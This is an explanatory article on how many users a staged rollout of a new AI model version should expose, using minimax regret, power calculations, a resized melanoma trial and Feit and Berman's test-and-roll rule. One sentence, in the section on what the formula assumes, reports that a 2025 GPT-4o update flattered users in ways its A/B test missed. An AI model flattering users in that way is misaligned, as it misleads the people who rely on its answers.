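# How many users should a staged rollout test a new AI model on? Minimax-regret sizing and the cost to exposed users

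## Staged rollouts and the two costs of a trial

In a staged rollout, a company releases a new version of a product to a growing share of its users and decides at each stage whether to continue or stop. Software companies have long shipped ordinary code this way, and AI companies now do the same with new versions of their models. The method limits the damage from a bad version, because most users keep the old one until the company has seen how the new one behaves. The company must choose how many users should get the new version before it makes its decision.

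If the trial is too small, luck can make the worse version look better, and the company then gives it to everybody. If the trial is too large, many people keep using the worse version after the company has enough evidence to choose. Statistical decision theory, which judges a procedure by the results of the decisions it leads to, measures both losses in the same units, so a company can add them and look for a trial size that makes the sum small.

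### How an update reaches users

Before any users try a new model, developers run it on fixed sets of tasks and compare its scores with the old version's. GitHub's *The road to better completions* describes how the company inserts suggestions from the models behind its coding assistant, Copilot, into real code and counts how often the result builds and passes tests. Developers sometimes hold a new model back before release, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 over safety concerns, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

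*Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) notes that offline tests cannot fully predict what happens in live use. Further checks therefore use live traffic. One option is to copy real requests to the candidate and record its answers without showing them to anyone. *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026) places this stage between the offline check and the first real exposure. It tests the candidate with realistic prompts and load, but it cannot show how people react to the answers, since nobody sees them.

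The company then runs a canary trial, giving the new version to a small group and watching for problems. Google's guide *Canarying Releases* calls this "effectively an A/B testing process". Strictly, an A/B test assigns users at random to the old or new version and compares their outcomes. OpenAI runs a small A/B test after its offline and safety checks, according to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Random assignment matters because it makes small changes easier to detect. *Safe Velocity* (Xia, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2019) reports that at Microsoft, watching a metric over time as a release spreads reliably reveals only changes of 10% or more, whereas randomised comparisons can often detect changes below 1%.

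If the canary shows no problems, the company moves on to larger groups. At Microsoft, these groups range from fewer than a hundred employees to millions of customers. OpenAI began gradually releasing GPT-6.1 Terra to paying accounts in October 2026 (*Versioonimärkmed*, the Estonian edition of OpenAI's release notes). If something goes wrong, the company rolls back to the old version. In June 2025, OpenAI withdrew a version of its o4-mini model less than a week after deploying it because automated monitoring had detected a rise in content flags (OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* give no figure for the rise).

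People in the early stages have not always volunteered. GitHub's *Evaluation models in auto for individual plans* (2026) tells individual Copilot users that automatic model selection may give them a model still under evaluation, unless they turn this off in their settings.

*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends a first stage of 5–10% of traffic for 24 to 48 hours. Google's guide shows how a small canary limits the harm from a bug. If a bug makes 20% of requests fail, exposing 5% of traffic to it produces an overall failure rate of 1%. The guide also warns that a canary must be large enough, and last long enough, to represent the full deployment, and it leaves the balance to judgement and past experience. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) observes that canary releases of models whose data shift over time have had little formal treatment, and proposes experimenting with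 the window sizes and rollback margins instead of relying on "fixed operational folklore".

### Welfare, regret and minimax regret

Take a company with 10 million users and an update ready to ship. The outcome is whether a user rates the week's use as good, and about 70% do so now. Welfare is the outcome the decision-maker wants to maximise, added up over everyone affected, so here it is the number of good weeks. N, the number of people affected by the decision, is 10 million, with each user counted once. (A company could reasonably count more than one week. For website tests, Feit and Berman (2018), in *Test & Roll*, set N to the traffic expected over some period after the test.)

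Suppose the update will either raise the share of good weeks to 75% or lower it to 68%. Regret is the welfare lost compared with giving everyone the better version from the start.

| Choice | Update is better (75%) | Update is worse (68%) | Largest regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Release to everyone | 7.5 million good weeks, regret 0 | 6.8 million good weeks, regret 200,000 | 200,000 |
| Keep the old version | 7.0 million good weeks, regret 500,000 | 7.0 million good weeks, regret 0 | 500,000 |

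Minimax regret means choosing the option whose largest possible regret is smallest, without assigning probabilities to the possibilities. Here it favours release. A company that cared only about worst-case welfare would keep the old version, since 7.0 million good weeks is more than 6.8 million, and would ignore the half a million good weeks it might forgo. *Trial Size for Near-Optimal Choice Between Surveillance and Aggressive Treatment* (2019) traces the idea to a 1951 essay by Leonard Savage, which responded to Abraham Wald's founding work on statistical decision theory.

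The obvious alternative is to assign probabilities to the two worlds and maximise expected welfare. Manski and Tetenov (2015), in *Clinical Trial Design Enabling ε-Optimal Treatment Rules*, find this approach compelling when the decision-maker has a credible prior, meaning a probability distribution over the possibilities before seeing any data. They argue that people often have none. Minimax regret also requires judgement, because somebody has to decide which worlds are possible. If the company adds a world in which the update lowers the share to 60%, releasing it could mean a million fewer good weeks, and the minimax-regret choice becomes keeping the old version.

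### The regret of a trial

A trial gives the company evidence before it chooses. The company puts m users into the trial, half on each version, then gives the remaining N − m users whichever version did better. Feit and Berman call this design test-and-roll. *How Much to Experiment?* (Kawato and Sakaguchi, 2026) derives a simple form for its regret by subtracting expected welfare from the best achievable welfare.

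Let b be the average outcome under the better version and w the average under the worse one. The treatment effect τ is the new version's average minus the old version's, so its size |τ| equals b − w. Let e be the chance that the company picks the worse version after the trial. Then:

- If everyone had the better version from the start, welfare would be Nb.
- Expected welfare inside the trial is (m/2)b + (m/2)w.
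- Expected welfare after the trial is (N − m)[(1 − e)b + ew].

Subtracting the last two from the first leaves

regret = m|τ|/2 + (N − m)|τ|e.

The first term is the cost to people in the trial. Half of them get the worse version and lose |τ| each on average. This is true even if the update is an improvement, because the comparison group then loses by not getting it. This term grows linearly with m.

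The second term is the risk at rollout. With probability e, all N − m remaining users get the worse version and lose |τ| each. A larger m shrinks this term, mostly because more data make a wrong choice less likely, and slightly because fewer users remain.

The value of e depends on how the company reads the results. Under the empirical success rule, the company gives everyone the version with the higher average outcome in the trial, however narrow the margin. Kawato and Sakaguchi show that no other rule has a smaller maximum regret for a given m when the estimates are normally distributed and the effects and variances are bounded, though the rule may look reckless to anyone trained on significance tests.

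Under this rule the company errs when chance reverses the sign of the measured difference. In a large trial that difference is approximately normal, centred on τ, with variance 2(s₁² + s₀²)/m, where s₁ and s₀ are the standard deviations of outcomes between users in the two arms. So

e = Φ(−ρ√(m/2)), with ρ = |τ|/√(s₁² + s₀²).

Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x, and ρ is the signal-to-noise ratio. For a yes-or-no outcome with a 70% success rate, s is √(0.7 × 0.3), or about 0.46. If both arms have that s, a true difference of one percentage point gives a ρ of about 0.015, which is a faint signal. The formula gives the following results for 10 million users, with losses counted in good weeks.

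| Users in the trial (m) | Cost inside the trial | Chance of picking the worse version (e) | Risk at rollout | Total regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 5 | 36.5% | 36,500 | 36,500 |
| 10,000 | 50 | 13.8% | 13,700 | 13,800 |
| 50,000 | 250 | 0.7% | 730 | 980 |
| 100,000 | 500 | 0.03% | 30 | 530 |
| 1,000,000 | 5,000 | almost 0 | almost 0 | 5,000 |

Going from 1,000 users to 10,000 costs 45 more good weeks inside the trial and saves nearly 23,000 afterwards. Going from 100,000 to a million costs 4,500 and saves about 30. Total regret is lowest at around 84,000 users. A 5% canary with a comparison group of equal size corresponds to the bottom row, roughly ten times as costly as it needs to be if a one-point change in good weeks is all that is at stake. (Canaries also look for crashes and rarer failures, which this outcome leaves out.)

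The company doesn't know τ before the trial, and the best trial size depends heavily on it. If the true difference is five points, a trial of 84,000 users loses about 2,100 good weeks, where a trial of 5,000 would have lost about 150. If the difference is a tenth of a point, the trial of 84,000 picks the worse version 38% of the time, for an expected loss of about 3,800 good weeks, and a trial of a million would have halved that loss. To apply minimax regret, the company finds the largest regret for each trial size m over every value of τ considered possible, then chooses the m with the smallest maximum. In the two-world example, a trial of 20,000 cuts the largest regret from 200,000 to about 500.

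### The power calculation

Most trials get their size another way. A power calculation starts from a hypothesis test and fixes two error rates: the chance of a false alarm (declaring a difference when there is none) and the chance of missing a true difference of size d. Medical convention, in the international guidance that Manski and Tetenov quote, sets the first at 5% or less and the second at 10–20%. Xia and colleagues describe the same method at Microsoft, where teams use it to decide how long each stage should last. Feit and Berman give the number needed in each arm as

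n ≈ (z₁ + z₂)² × 2s²/d²,

where z₁ is 1.96 for a 5% false-alarm rate and z₂ is 0.84 for a 20% chance of a miss. For a one-point difference in the example this comes to about 33,000 users per arm, or 66,000 in all.

That is fairly close to the 84,000 that minimises regret, but only by coincidence, because the power formula doesn't depend on N. A company with 100,000 users would get the same answer and put two thirds of them in the trial, with an expected loss of about 330 good weeks. The regret formula for that company is lowest near 18,500 users, where the expected loss is about 150 good weeks. A team that wanted to detect a difference of a twentieth of a point would need over 13 million users in each arm, more than the original company has.

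The formula also doesn't count the loss to people inside the trial. Feit and Berman further object that hypothesis testing treats every wrong decision as equally bad, though giving everyone a slightly worse version does almost no harm and giving them one that is five points worse does a lot. They add that a false alarm does no harm if the two versions really are equal and switching is free. But when switching is expensive, or a regulator has to guard against useless products, there is a case for being strict about false alarms.

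The larger loss may come from how people act on the test. Feit and Berman describe a common habit of keeping the existing version unless the difference is statistically significant. Suppose the update is one point better and the company runs the trial of 66,000 users. One time in five, the result falls short of significance and 9.9 million users go without the improvement, so expected regret is about 20,000 good weeks. Under the empirical success rule, the company would choose the wrong version about one time in 400 with the same data, and expected regret is under 600. The power calculation gives the amount of data a researcher needs to claim a difference with a chosen confidence, but a company has to choose a version whether or not it can make that claim.

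### What the formula takes for granted

The regret formula counts only harm that the trial measures before the decision. A user who rates the week as good but is worse off for it counts as a success. The GPT-4o update that OpenAI released in April 2025 did well in its A/B test but turned out to flatter users in ways the test did not track.

It also treats harm as reversible, assuming that a user on the worse version loses |τ| for the week and is then back to normal. That is about right for a slow or clumsy answer, but restoring the old model does not undo the harm to a user who acted on bad medical advice. Restoring the software can also be awkward. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* points out that rolling back a model may require rolling back the data transformations and search indexes it depends on.

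Manski and Tetenov also explicitly assume that welfare adds up across people and that one person's outcome does not depend on which version other people get. The second assumption can fail on shared machines, where, according to Google's guide, a bad canary can degrade service for the comparison group too. The formula also applies only if the m users in the trial resemble the other N − m. Early stages full of employees and enthusiasts don't meet this condition.

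Giving every user's good weeks equal weight is a moral choice as well as a convenience. In the example, a one-point drop means 100,000 lost good weeks, and the formula gives the same regret whether those losses are spread across all 10 million users or fall entirely on the speakers of one language.

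## A melanoma trial resized: enough patients for a near-optimal choice

The company in the example could not find its best trial size without knowing τ, and doctors who compare two treatments have the same problem. In *Sufficient Trial Size to Inform Clinical Practice* (2016), the economists Charles Manski and Aleksey Tetenov proposed a way to choose a trial size without knowing τ. The planner first chooses ε, the largest average loss per person they will tolerate, and then enrols enough people to keep regret at or below ε whatever the true effect is. Manski and Tetenov call a decision rule ε-optimal if it keeps regret within this limit.

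Regret counts only people treated after the trial, and it equals the difference between the two treatments, |τ|, times the chance of picking the worse one. If a good outcome counts as 1 and a bad one as 0, an ε of 0.01 allows an expected loss of one good outcome per hundred people. When the treatments differ by less than ε, choosing the worse one still meets the standard, so the trial only needs enough patients to limit wrong choices when the difference is larger.

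### From Wald to small samples

In 1945 Wald described a statistical decision as a game against nature. The decision-maker picks a rule for turning data into a choice, and nature picks the truth that makes the expected loss largest. The minimax rule keeps that largest expected loss as small as possible. Wald proved that, under certain conditions, it also minimises the average expected loss under the least favourable distribution, the mixture of possible truths that is worst for the decision-maker.

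Savage called minimising the largest loss "ultra-pessimistic". An example in Manski's lectures, *Statistical Decision Theory for Treatment Choice*, shows why. Doctors know the success rate of an old treatment and run a trial of a new one. To maximise worst-case welfare, they should never adopt the new treatment, however well it does in the trial, which makes the trial pointless. This is because any rule that might adopt the new treatment does worse than the old treatment if the new one is inferior. Under minimax regret, the best rule is close to the empirical success rule, which adopts the new treatment if its success rate in the trial is higher than the old treatment's known rate.

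As Herman Chernoff pointed out in 1954, minimax regret has the odd property that adding an option nobody picks can change the choice between the others. Suppose version A yields a welfare of 6 in one possible world and 3 in another, while B yields 3 and 7. B has the smaller maximum regret, 3 against 4. If we add version C, which yields 10 and 0, B's maximum regret rises to 7 while A's stays at 4, so the criterion now favours A.

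Outside Bayesian statistics, work on the theory had largely stopped by the 1960s. Manski suspects that the mathematics was too hard and that statisticians had lost interest in decisions, as opposed to estimates and tests. He took the theory up again, and in *Statistical Treatment Rules for Heterogeneous Populations* (Manski 2004) he derived a simple upper limit on the maximum regret of the empirical success rule and used it to find a sample size that is certain to be sufficient. In *ELEVEN*, Schlag (2006) found a rule that attains minimax regret exactly for two treatments. It needs 11 observations in all to hold maximum regret to 0.05.

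Stoye (2009), in *Minimax regret treatment choice with finite samples*, returned to Wald's game, guessed the least favourable distribution and verified the guess. For yes-or-no outcomes and arms of equal size, the empirical success rule is exactly the minimax-regret rule if a coin toss settles ties. The result extends to any outcome between 0 and 1 if each outcome is randomly converted to a 0 or a 1 before the rule is applied. An outcome of 0.7, for example, becomes a 1 with probability 70% and a 0 otherwise.

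Stoye also came to doubt the criterion because of how it handles people who belong to different groups. If the planner assumes nothing about how alike the groups are, the minimax-regret rule uses only the data from a person's own group. As the number of groups grows, most have no data, and ignoring the trial does as well as anything else. Stoye (2012), in *Minimax regret treatment choice with covariates or with limited validity of experiments*, shows that the problem goes away if the planner assumes a limit on how far average outcomes can differ between groups. When that limit is tight enough, the rule pools everyone's data.

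### How many people in each arm

Manski's limit is easy to derive. Put n people in each arm, let every outcome lie between 0 and 1, and use the empirical success rule. A wrong choice then requires the measured difference to miss τ by at least |τ|, in the wrong direction. Hoeffding's inequality, a 1963 result about averages of independent bounded observations, puts the chance of this at no more than exp(−nτ²). So

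regret ≤ |τ| exp(−nτ²).

Small differences cost little even when the choice is wrong, and large ones are hard to get wrong. The right-hand side peaks in between, at |τ| = 1/√(2n), where it equals 1/√(2en). (Here e is the constant 2.718, not the chance of error.) Setting this equal to ε gives

n = 1/(2eε²).

For an ε of 0.01, that is about 1,840 people per arm.

The normal approximation gives a much smaller number. Let V be the sum of the two arms' outcome variances, so that regret is |τ|Φ(−|τ|√(n/V)). Write x for |τ|√(n/V), and regret becomes √(V/n) times xΦ(−x). The quantity xΦ(−x) is never more than about 0.17, a value it reaches when x is about 0.75. Maximum regret is therefore about 0.17√(V/n), and

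n ≈ 0.0289V/ε².

With yes-or-no outcomes, V reaches its maximum of 0.5 when both success rates are 50%. Using that value and an ε of 0.01 gives 145 patients per arm, the same number Manski and Tetenov get by computing regret exactly.

The two answers differ because Hoeffding's inequality is very loose here. At the treatment difference where the bound on regret peaks, it allows a 61% chance of picking the worse treatment, compared with 50% for a coin toss and 16% under the normal approximation. The bound overstates maximum regret by a factor of about 3.6. The required sample size grows with the square of that factor, so using the bound requires nearly 13 times as many people.

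The table gives Manski and Tetenov's figures for the number of people needed in each arm. The last column applies if doctors adopt the new treatment only when a one-sided test finds it significantly better at the 5% level.

| ε | Empirical success rule, exact | Empirical success rule, Hoeffding bound | 5% significance test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 145 | 1,840 | 3,488 |
| 0.03 | 17 | 205 | 382 |
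| 0.05 | 6 | 74 | 138 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 19 | 33 |
| 0.15 | 1 | 9 | 16 |

The test needs so many more people because it rarely adopts a treatment that is only a little better. When the improvement is tiny, the test fails to adopt the treatment almost 95% of the time. Tetenov (2017), in *Choosing sample size in randomized experiments*, puts the maximum regret of such a test at about five times that of the empirical success rule, so the test needs about 25 times the sample to match the rule.

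One patient per arm is too few for most purposes. It is enough for an ε of 0.15 only because that allows an expected loss of up to 15 good outcomes per hundred people, which is a very low standard.

The loose bound is still useful where an exact calculation is too difficult, for instance with more than two treatments. Manski and Tetenov apply a version of it to a trial that compared six drugs for high blood pressure with a placebo. The investigators considered a difference of 15 percentage points clinically important. With ε at 0.15, 81 patients in each of the seven arms would have been enough, whereas the trial had between 178 and 188 per arm.

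### The melanoma trial

When melanoma spreads, it usually first reaches one or a few nearby lymph nodes, called the sentinel nodes. Surgeons remove these to check for cancer. If they find it, the usual next step used to be completion dissection, the removal of the remaining nodes in that region. The second Multicenter Selective Lymphadenectomy Trial, MSLT-II, tested whether this helped. Faries, Thompson and colleagues (2017) report in *Completion Dissection or Observation for Sentinel-Node Metastasis in Melanoma* that 63 centres randomly assigned patients either to immediate dissection or to observation, with regular ultrasound scans and surgery only if cancer came back in the nodes.

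The investigators used a power calculation to choose the trial's size, estimating that 1,925 patients would give an 83% chance of detecting a difference of five percentage points in survival from melanoma. Between December 2004 and March 2014, they assigned 971 patients to dissection and 968 to observation. Among patients who received their assigned treatment, three-year survival was 86% in both groups, but 24.1% of the dissection group developed lymphedema, a chronic swelling, compared with 6.3% of the observation group.

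Manski and Tetenov's reanalysis, *Trial Size for Near-Optimal Choice Between Surveillance and Aggressive Treatment*, finds that 244 patients per arm, or 488 in all, would have been enough. The number depends on two choices.

Manski and Tetenov score a patient's welfare as 1 if the patient survives three years and 0 if not. They subtract 0.2 if a dissection patient gets lymphedema, whether or not the patient survives, a penalty they took from research into how patients themselves rate the condition. The investigators had accepted a 17% chance of missing a five-percentage-point difference, so Manski and Tetenov multiply 0.17 by 0.05 and set ε at 0.0085.

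The normal approximation reproduces their answer. The lymphedema penalty widens the range of possible outcomes and raises the worst-case V from 0.5 to about 0.61. Dividing 0.17 by 0.0085 and squaring gives 400, and multiplying by 0.61 gives 244 patients per arm. The 0.17 comes from the normal curve and matches the investigators' 17% only by coincidence. Without the side effect, about 200 patients per arm would be enough.

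This figure is cautious because it allows for any survival rate, and outcomes vary most when about half the patients survive. If survival is near the 86% that the trial found, V is only about 0.25, and roughly 100 patients per arm would meet the same standard.

A near-optimal trial can still favour the worse treatment. If the trial's survival and lymphedema rates are the true ones, and lymphedema is counted in both groups, observation is better than dissection by 0.036 on the welfare scale. A trial with 244 patients per arm would still have favoured dissection about 13% of the time, compared with about 1% for the actual trial. The smaller trial qualifies as near-optimal because its expected loss, 13% of 0.036, is under 0.005, well within ε.

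### Who chooses ε, and who has to be convinced

The choice of ε largely determines the size of the trial, because n depends on the square of ε. Manski and Tetenov's 2015 paper suggests using the smallest clinically important difference. For MSLT-II that would be 0.05 instead of 0.0085, and the normal approximation then gives about seven patients per arm. The theory doesn't determine which value is right. The power calculation has the same weakness, since it also needs a smallest important difference. Tetenov mentions a suspicion that researchers often pick that difference to justify a sample size they had already settled on. ε does at least have a plain meaning that patients and doctors can debate.

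The MSLT-II investigators probably accepted a maximum regret above 0.0085, which is the expected loss if the true difference is exactly five points. A significance test has a higher expected loss at somewhat smaller differences because it misses them more often. In Manski and Tetenov's 2015 calculations, a one-sided test with an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference has an expected loss of 0.01 at that difference but a maximum regret of 0.0167. A planner satisfied with the conventional design's maximum regret could therefore justify a larger ε and an even smaller trial.

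A harder objection is that the reanalysis accounts for survival and lymphedema but leaves out other outcomes a patient may well care about. Dissection also kept the nearby nodes free of cancer more often (92% of patients at three years, against 77%) and gave doctors better information about how far the disease had spread. Manski and Tetenov reply that their method works with any welfare function, which is true, but someone has to specify that function before the trial and give each outcome a weight. The 0.2 is also an average over very different cases. Faries and colleagues classed the swelling as mild in 64% of the patients who had it and severe in 3%.

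A trial also has to persuade doctors. A German trial, DeCOG-SLT, had already compared the same two treatments in 483 patients, almost exactly the number that Manski and Tetenov call sufficient, and found no benefit from dissection. But Faries and colleagues wrote that its size and length of follow-up left too much uncertainty for a definitive conclusion, and a later review, *Selective Sentinel Node Dissection in Melanoma with Trends and Future Directions*, also notes its limited statistical power. In contrast, MDedge, a medical news site, reported the larger trial under the line "Results should change practice".

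A doctor following the empirical success rule would have chosen observation after either trial. In the smaller German trial, the rate of distant spread or death was slightly higher with dissection (a ratio of 1.08, with a 90% confidence interval from 0.83 to 1.39), before counting any side effects. The larger trial added confidence in the same choice. But if doctors won't change what they do without that confidence, 244 is the wrong number, because it is based on the assumption that they will act on the higher average. The significance-test column of the table is closer to how such doctors behave.

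Manski and Tetenov limit their claim to trials that help clinicians choose between treatments already in use. They exclude drug-approval trials, where a regulator must also consider the incentives of the firm running the trial. A company testing its own update is closer to the clinician's position because it doesn't have to convince anyone else.

### From patients to users

The guarantee depends on who can enter the trial. If a fraction κ of the population could never have taken part, and the planner assumes nothing about how those people respond, Manski and Tetenov's bound on regret increases by κ. With ε at 0.01, a canary that cannot reach 2% of users has no guarantee at any size. If it cannot reach 0.5%, the Hoeffding sample size rises from 1,840 per arm to about 7,300. Assuming nothing about the missing users is a severe standard, and a company may have good reason to think they resemble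 the rest.

To keep regret within 0.01 for every group of users, the company needs 145 users per arm in each group, however small the group is. A service in 50 languages would therefore need 14,500 users in its two-arm trial. If only the overall average matters, Manski and Tetenov's best allocation makes each group's sample proportional to its population share raised to the power of 2/3. A language with 1/64 as many speakers as another then gets 1/16 as many places in the trial.

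The larger problem for a rollout is that the rule doesn't include N. Manski and Tetenov treat the population as infinite and leave finite populations for later research. The rule therefore gives 145 people per arm for both a hospital with 5,000 future patients and a company with 10 million users. For the company, an ε of 0.01 allows an expected loss of up to 100,000 good outcomes. The company would have tested only 290 people, and could easily have tested a hundred times as many.

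The rule also ignores losses inside the trial, and the melanoma case shows why both omissions matter. The actual trial sent 727 more patients to dissection than a 488-patient trial would have. Assuming again that the observed rates are true, those patients lost an average of 0.036 in welfare each, but the larger trial made a wrong choice for everyone else less likely. The two effects balance at a total of roughly 6,400 patients, including those in the trial. The 488-patient trial loses less welfare overall if there are fewer patients than that, and the actual trial loses less if there are more.

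A company could try to fix the rule by lowering ε. To limit the expected loss after the trial to 1,000 good outcomes among 10 million users, it would set ε at 0.0001, and the formula would require about 1.4 million users in each arm. If the versions differed by one percentage point, the trial would lose more than 14,000 good outcomes, far more than the loss it was meant to prevent. *Determination of the optimal sample size for a clinical trial* avoids this problem in medicine by adding the outcomes of trial patients to those of everyone still awaiting treatment, but its method requires a prior. Feit and Berman also count losses both during and after the test, for websites and advertisements.

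## Feit and Berman's test-and-roll rule for websites and advertisements

Counting everyone's outcomes, both inside the trial and after it, is an old idea in medicine. *Anscombe's Model for Sequential Clinical Trials Revisited* (Jobjörnsson and Christensen, 2017) restates a problem that the statistician Frank Anscombe set out in 1963. A fixed number of patients, N, will need one of two treatments. Doctors treat them in pairs, one patient on each treatment, and see the results immediately. They must choose when to stop the trial and give all the remaining patients the treatment that looks better.

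*N-of-1 Trials in Pediatric Oncology* explains that testing everybody is no better for patients than testing nobody. If all N patients enter the trial, half of them get the worse treatment, and the doctors learn which one it was only when they have nobody left to treat. If the doctors guess without a trial, each patient has a 50% chance of getting the worse treatment. The best trial size is somewhere in between.

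Anscombe allowed doctors to stop after any pair. Cheng, Su and Berry (2003) fixed the trial's size in advance and looked for the size that maximises expected successes among all N patients. One of their examples has 100 patients, a standard treatment that works half the time, and a new treatment for which every success rate is equally likely. The best trial gives the new treatment to nine patients. They found that the best size grows with √N when N is large. *Determination of the optimal sample size for a clinical trial* extends this result to other kinds of outcome and notes that real trials have very rarely used the approach.

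Feit and Berman studied the same problem in marketing, where N might be the number of people on a mailing list. Their outcome is profit, but the algebra is the same for any measure of welfare that can be summed across people.

### Deriving the trial size

Suppose outcomes under both versions have the same standard deviation s between users. The company doesn't know either version's true average, so before the trial it treats each as an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. This prior favours neither version, and σ determines how far apart the two averages are likely to be. The average size of the treatment effect is 2σ/√π, or about 1.13σ.

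If the company knew which version was better, it could expect an average outcome of μ + σ/√π per user, which is σ/√π more than it could expect from choosing at random.

A trial with n users in each arm captures only part of this gain, because the company sometimes picks the wrong version. The fraction captured is √(n/(n + r)), where r = (s/σ)² is the number of users whose results would give the company as much information about a version as its prior does. The fraction is 71% when n equals r and 95% when n is ten times r.

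People inside the trial get μ on average, since half of them are on each version. Total expected welfare is therefore

Nμ + (N − 2n)(σ/√π)√(n/(n + r)).

A larger n raises the fraction captured but leaves fewer people to benefit from it. Setting the derivative with respect to n to zero gives

4n² + 6rn = rN,

and the positive solution is Feit and Berman's formula for each arm:

n = √((N/4)(s/σ)² + ((3/4)(s/σ)²)²) − (3/4)(s/σ)².

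The preceding equation also implies that 6rn is less than rN, so the two arms together never include more than a third of the population. Kawato and Sakaguchi reach the same limit without a prior. After the trial, the company follows the empirical success rule.

This method maximises expected welfare under a prior, so it is not a minimax-regret rule. It keeps regret small on average over the effects the company thinks likely, but regret at a particular effect can be much larger than that average.

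### Why the size grows with √N

When N is much larger than r, the formula is close to n = (s/2σ)√N. A company with four times as many users should therefore run a trial about twice as large, which exposes a smaller share of its users.

Each of the 2n people in the trial gives up σ/√π on average, for a total loss of 2nσ/√π. The loss after rollout is roughly Ns²/(2√πσn), which is proportional to 1/n. More data would reduce this loss much faster for a single known effect, but the company is averaging over many possible effects, and nearly all of its mistakes come from effects close to zero. Quadrupling the trial halves both the range of effects small enough to mislead the company and the typical loss from a mistake, so the loss after rollout falls to a quarter. Since the trial loss is proportional to n and the rollout loss to N/n, their sum is smallest when n is proportional to √N.

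At that size, each loss is s√N/√π. This doesn't depend on σ because when the versions are likely to differ more, each person on the worse one loses more, but the company needs fewer people to identify it. Feit and Berman prove that total expected regret is at most 3s√N/√π. Their bound is higher than the sum of the two losses, 2s√N/√π, because they use a looser inequality for the second loss.

Their proof assumes that N is more than 4(s/σ)². When N is smaller, the versions are so alike that even choosing at random would give a regret of at most 2s√N/√π, so the limit still holds. A trial sized by a power calculation has no such limit, because the calculation ignores N and regret eventually grows in proportion to N.

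The test-and-roll sample size grows roughly in proportion to s, the standard deviation of individual outcomes, while the size from a power calculation grows with s². The two sizes therefore differ most where individual outcomes vary most.

### Websites, display advertising and catalogues

Feit and Berman applied the method to three kinds of marketing, using past experiments to estimate the priors. The table shows regret as a share of the profit (or clicks, for websites) expected under perfect knowledge. The last column is for Thompson sampling, an alternative that keeps adjusting who gets which version.

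| Application | N | Test-and-roll, per arm | Power calculation, per arm | Wrong choices, test-and-roll | Regret, test-and-roll | Regret, Thompson sampling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Websites | 100,000 | 2,284 | 18,468 | 10.0% | 0.22% | 0.03% |
| Display advertising | 1,000,000 | 11,391 | 4,782,433 | 6.9% | 0.89% | 0.29% |
| Catalogues | 100,000 | 588 without, 1,884 with | 7,822 without, about 16,000 with | 6.4% | 1.68% | 0.57% |

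The website prior came from 2,101 A/B tests on many different sites. On average 68% of visitors clicked, and σ was 0.03. The power calculation sized the test to detect a 2% relative improvement in the click rate. With a test of that size, the company picks the worse page 3.6% of the time, compared with 10.0% under test-and-roll, but it can expect 476 fewer clicks because so many visitors see the worse page during the test. This comparison favors the power calculation, since it assumes that the company chooses the page with the higher average even when the difference isn't significant.

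A regret of 0.22% looks small partly because it is a share of all clicks, about 68,000 of which would happen whichever page the company chose. Test-and-roll loses 9% of the roughly 1,700 clicks that depend on the choice, while the power calculation loses 37%.

In the display advertising case, the company is deciding whether to advertise. Sales per person have a standard deviation of about $104, so a test sized by a power calculation to detect a difference of 19 cents would need nearly ten times as many people as the whole population.

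For catalogues, the prior came from 30 tests by one retailer. Feit and Berman estimated that customers spend about $30 in the month after getting a catalogue and $19 without one. A catalogue costs about 80 cents to send, but they expected 23% of mailings to reduce profit. The best test sends the catalogue to about three times as many people as it leaves out, because recipients' spending varies more and is likely to be higher. This offers a justification for the common practice of keeping only a small group without the advertisement.

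### Thompson sampling

In test-and-roll, the company chooses a version once and keeps it. Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933, instead assigns each new user to a version with a probability equal to the current chance that it is the better one. The company updates that chance after seeing the outcome. Gradually, more of the new users get the version that is doing better, and later results can correct an unlucky start.

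Thompson sampling has lower regret than test-and-roll in all three applications. Feit and Berman call the differences small, and both methods have regret that grows with √N. But in the website application, test-and-roll loses about 157 clicks, compared with about 21 for Thompson sampling. Test-and-roll also has more very bad results, because the company occasionally gives everyone the wrong version and never finds out. The gap between the two methods widens when there are more than two versions.

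The case for test-and-roll is mainly practical. Thompson sampling works best when users arrive one at a time and their outcomes appear quickly. Clicks appear quickly, but in the example with 10 million users, it takes a week to observe whether a user has had a good week. In a reply on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, a writer who is apparently Feit or Berman reports hearing from many companies that had tried such methods and given them up. Keeping several randomly assigned versions running made their systems slower and harder to test, and customer service staff didn't know which version a customer had seen.

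### Ten million users

In the running example, N is 10 million and s is about 0.46. A company that will soon replace the model should use a smaller N. If σ is 0.01, the old and new versions differ by 1.1 percentage points on average. Then r is 2,100, and the formula gives about 70,900 users per arm, which puts 1.4% of all users in the two arms combined. The company picks the worse version about 5% of the time and loses about 1,600 good weeks on average, below Feit and Berman's upper limit of about 2,450.

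The table shows how the test size changes with σ. The last column gives the expected regret if the true σ is the one in that row but the company assumes 0.01 and tests 70,900 users per arm.

| σ | Average difference between versions | Users per arm | Share of all users in the trial | Expected regret, good weeks | Expected regret with 70,900 per arm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.001 | 0.11 points | 584,000 | 11.7% | 1,370 | 2,850 |
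| 0.003 | 0.34 points | 225,000 | 4.5% | 1,540 | 2,450 |
| 0.01 | 1.1 points | 70,900 | 1.4% | 1,610 | 1,610 |
| 0.03 | 3.4 points | 24,000 | 0.5% | 1,630 | 2,670 |

The best test size changes by a factor of 24 between the top and bottom rows, while expected regret hardly changes. Using the wrong σ increases expected regret, but even a tenfold error only about doubles it. Feit and Berman find that making the test too large by a given number of users does less damage than making it too small by the same number.

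These losses are averages over the prior, and the worst cases are higher. If the true difference is 0.18 points, a trial with 70,900 users per arm has an expected loss of about 4,200 good weeks. That is well above the 2,450 limit, which applies only to the average.

### Where the prior comes from

A company that has run many A/B tests can estimate σ from their results. *Empirical Bayes Estimation of Treatment Effects with Many A/B Tests* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2019) is a practical guide to such methods. The estimate has to describe how much two versions differ within one test. In the website data, the standard deviation of average click rates was 0.20 across tests and 0.03 between versions in the same test, and Feit and Berman correctly used 0.03.

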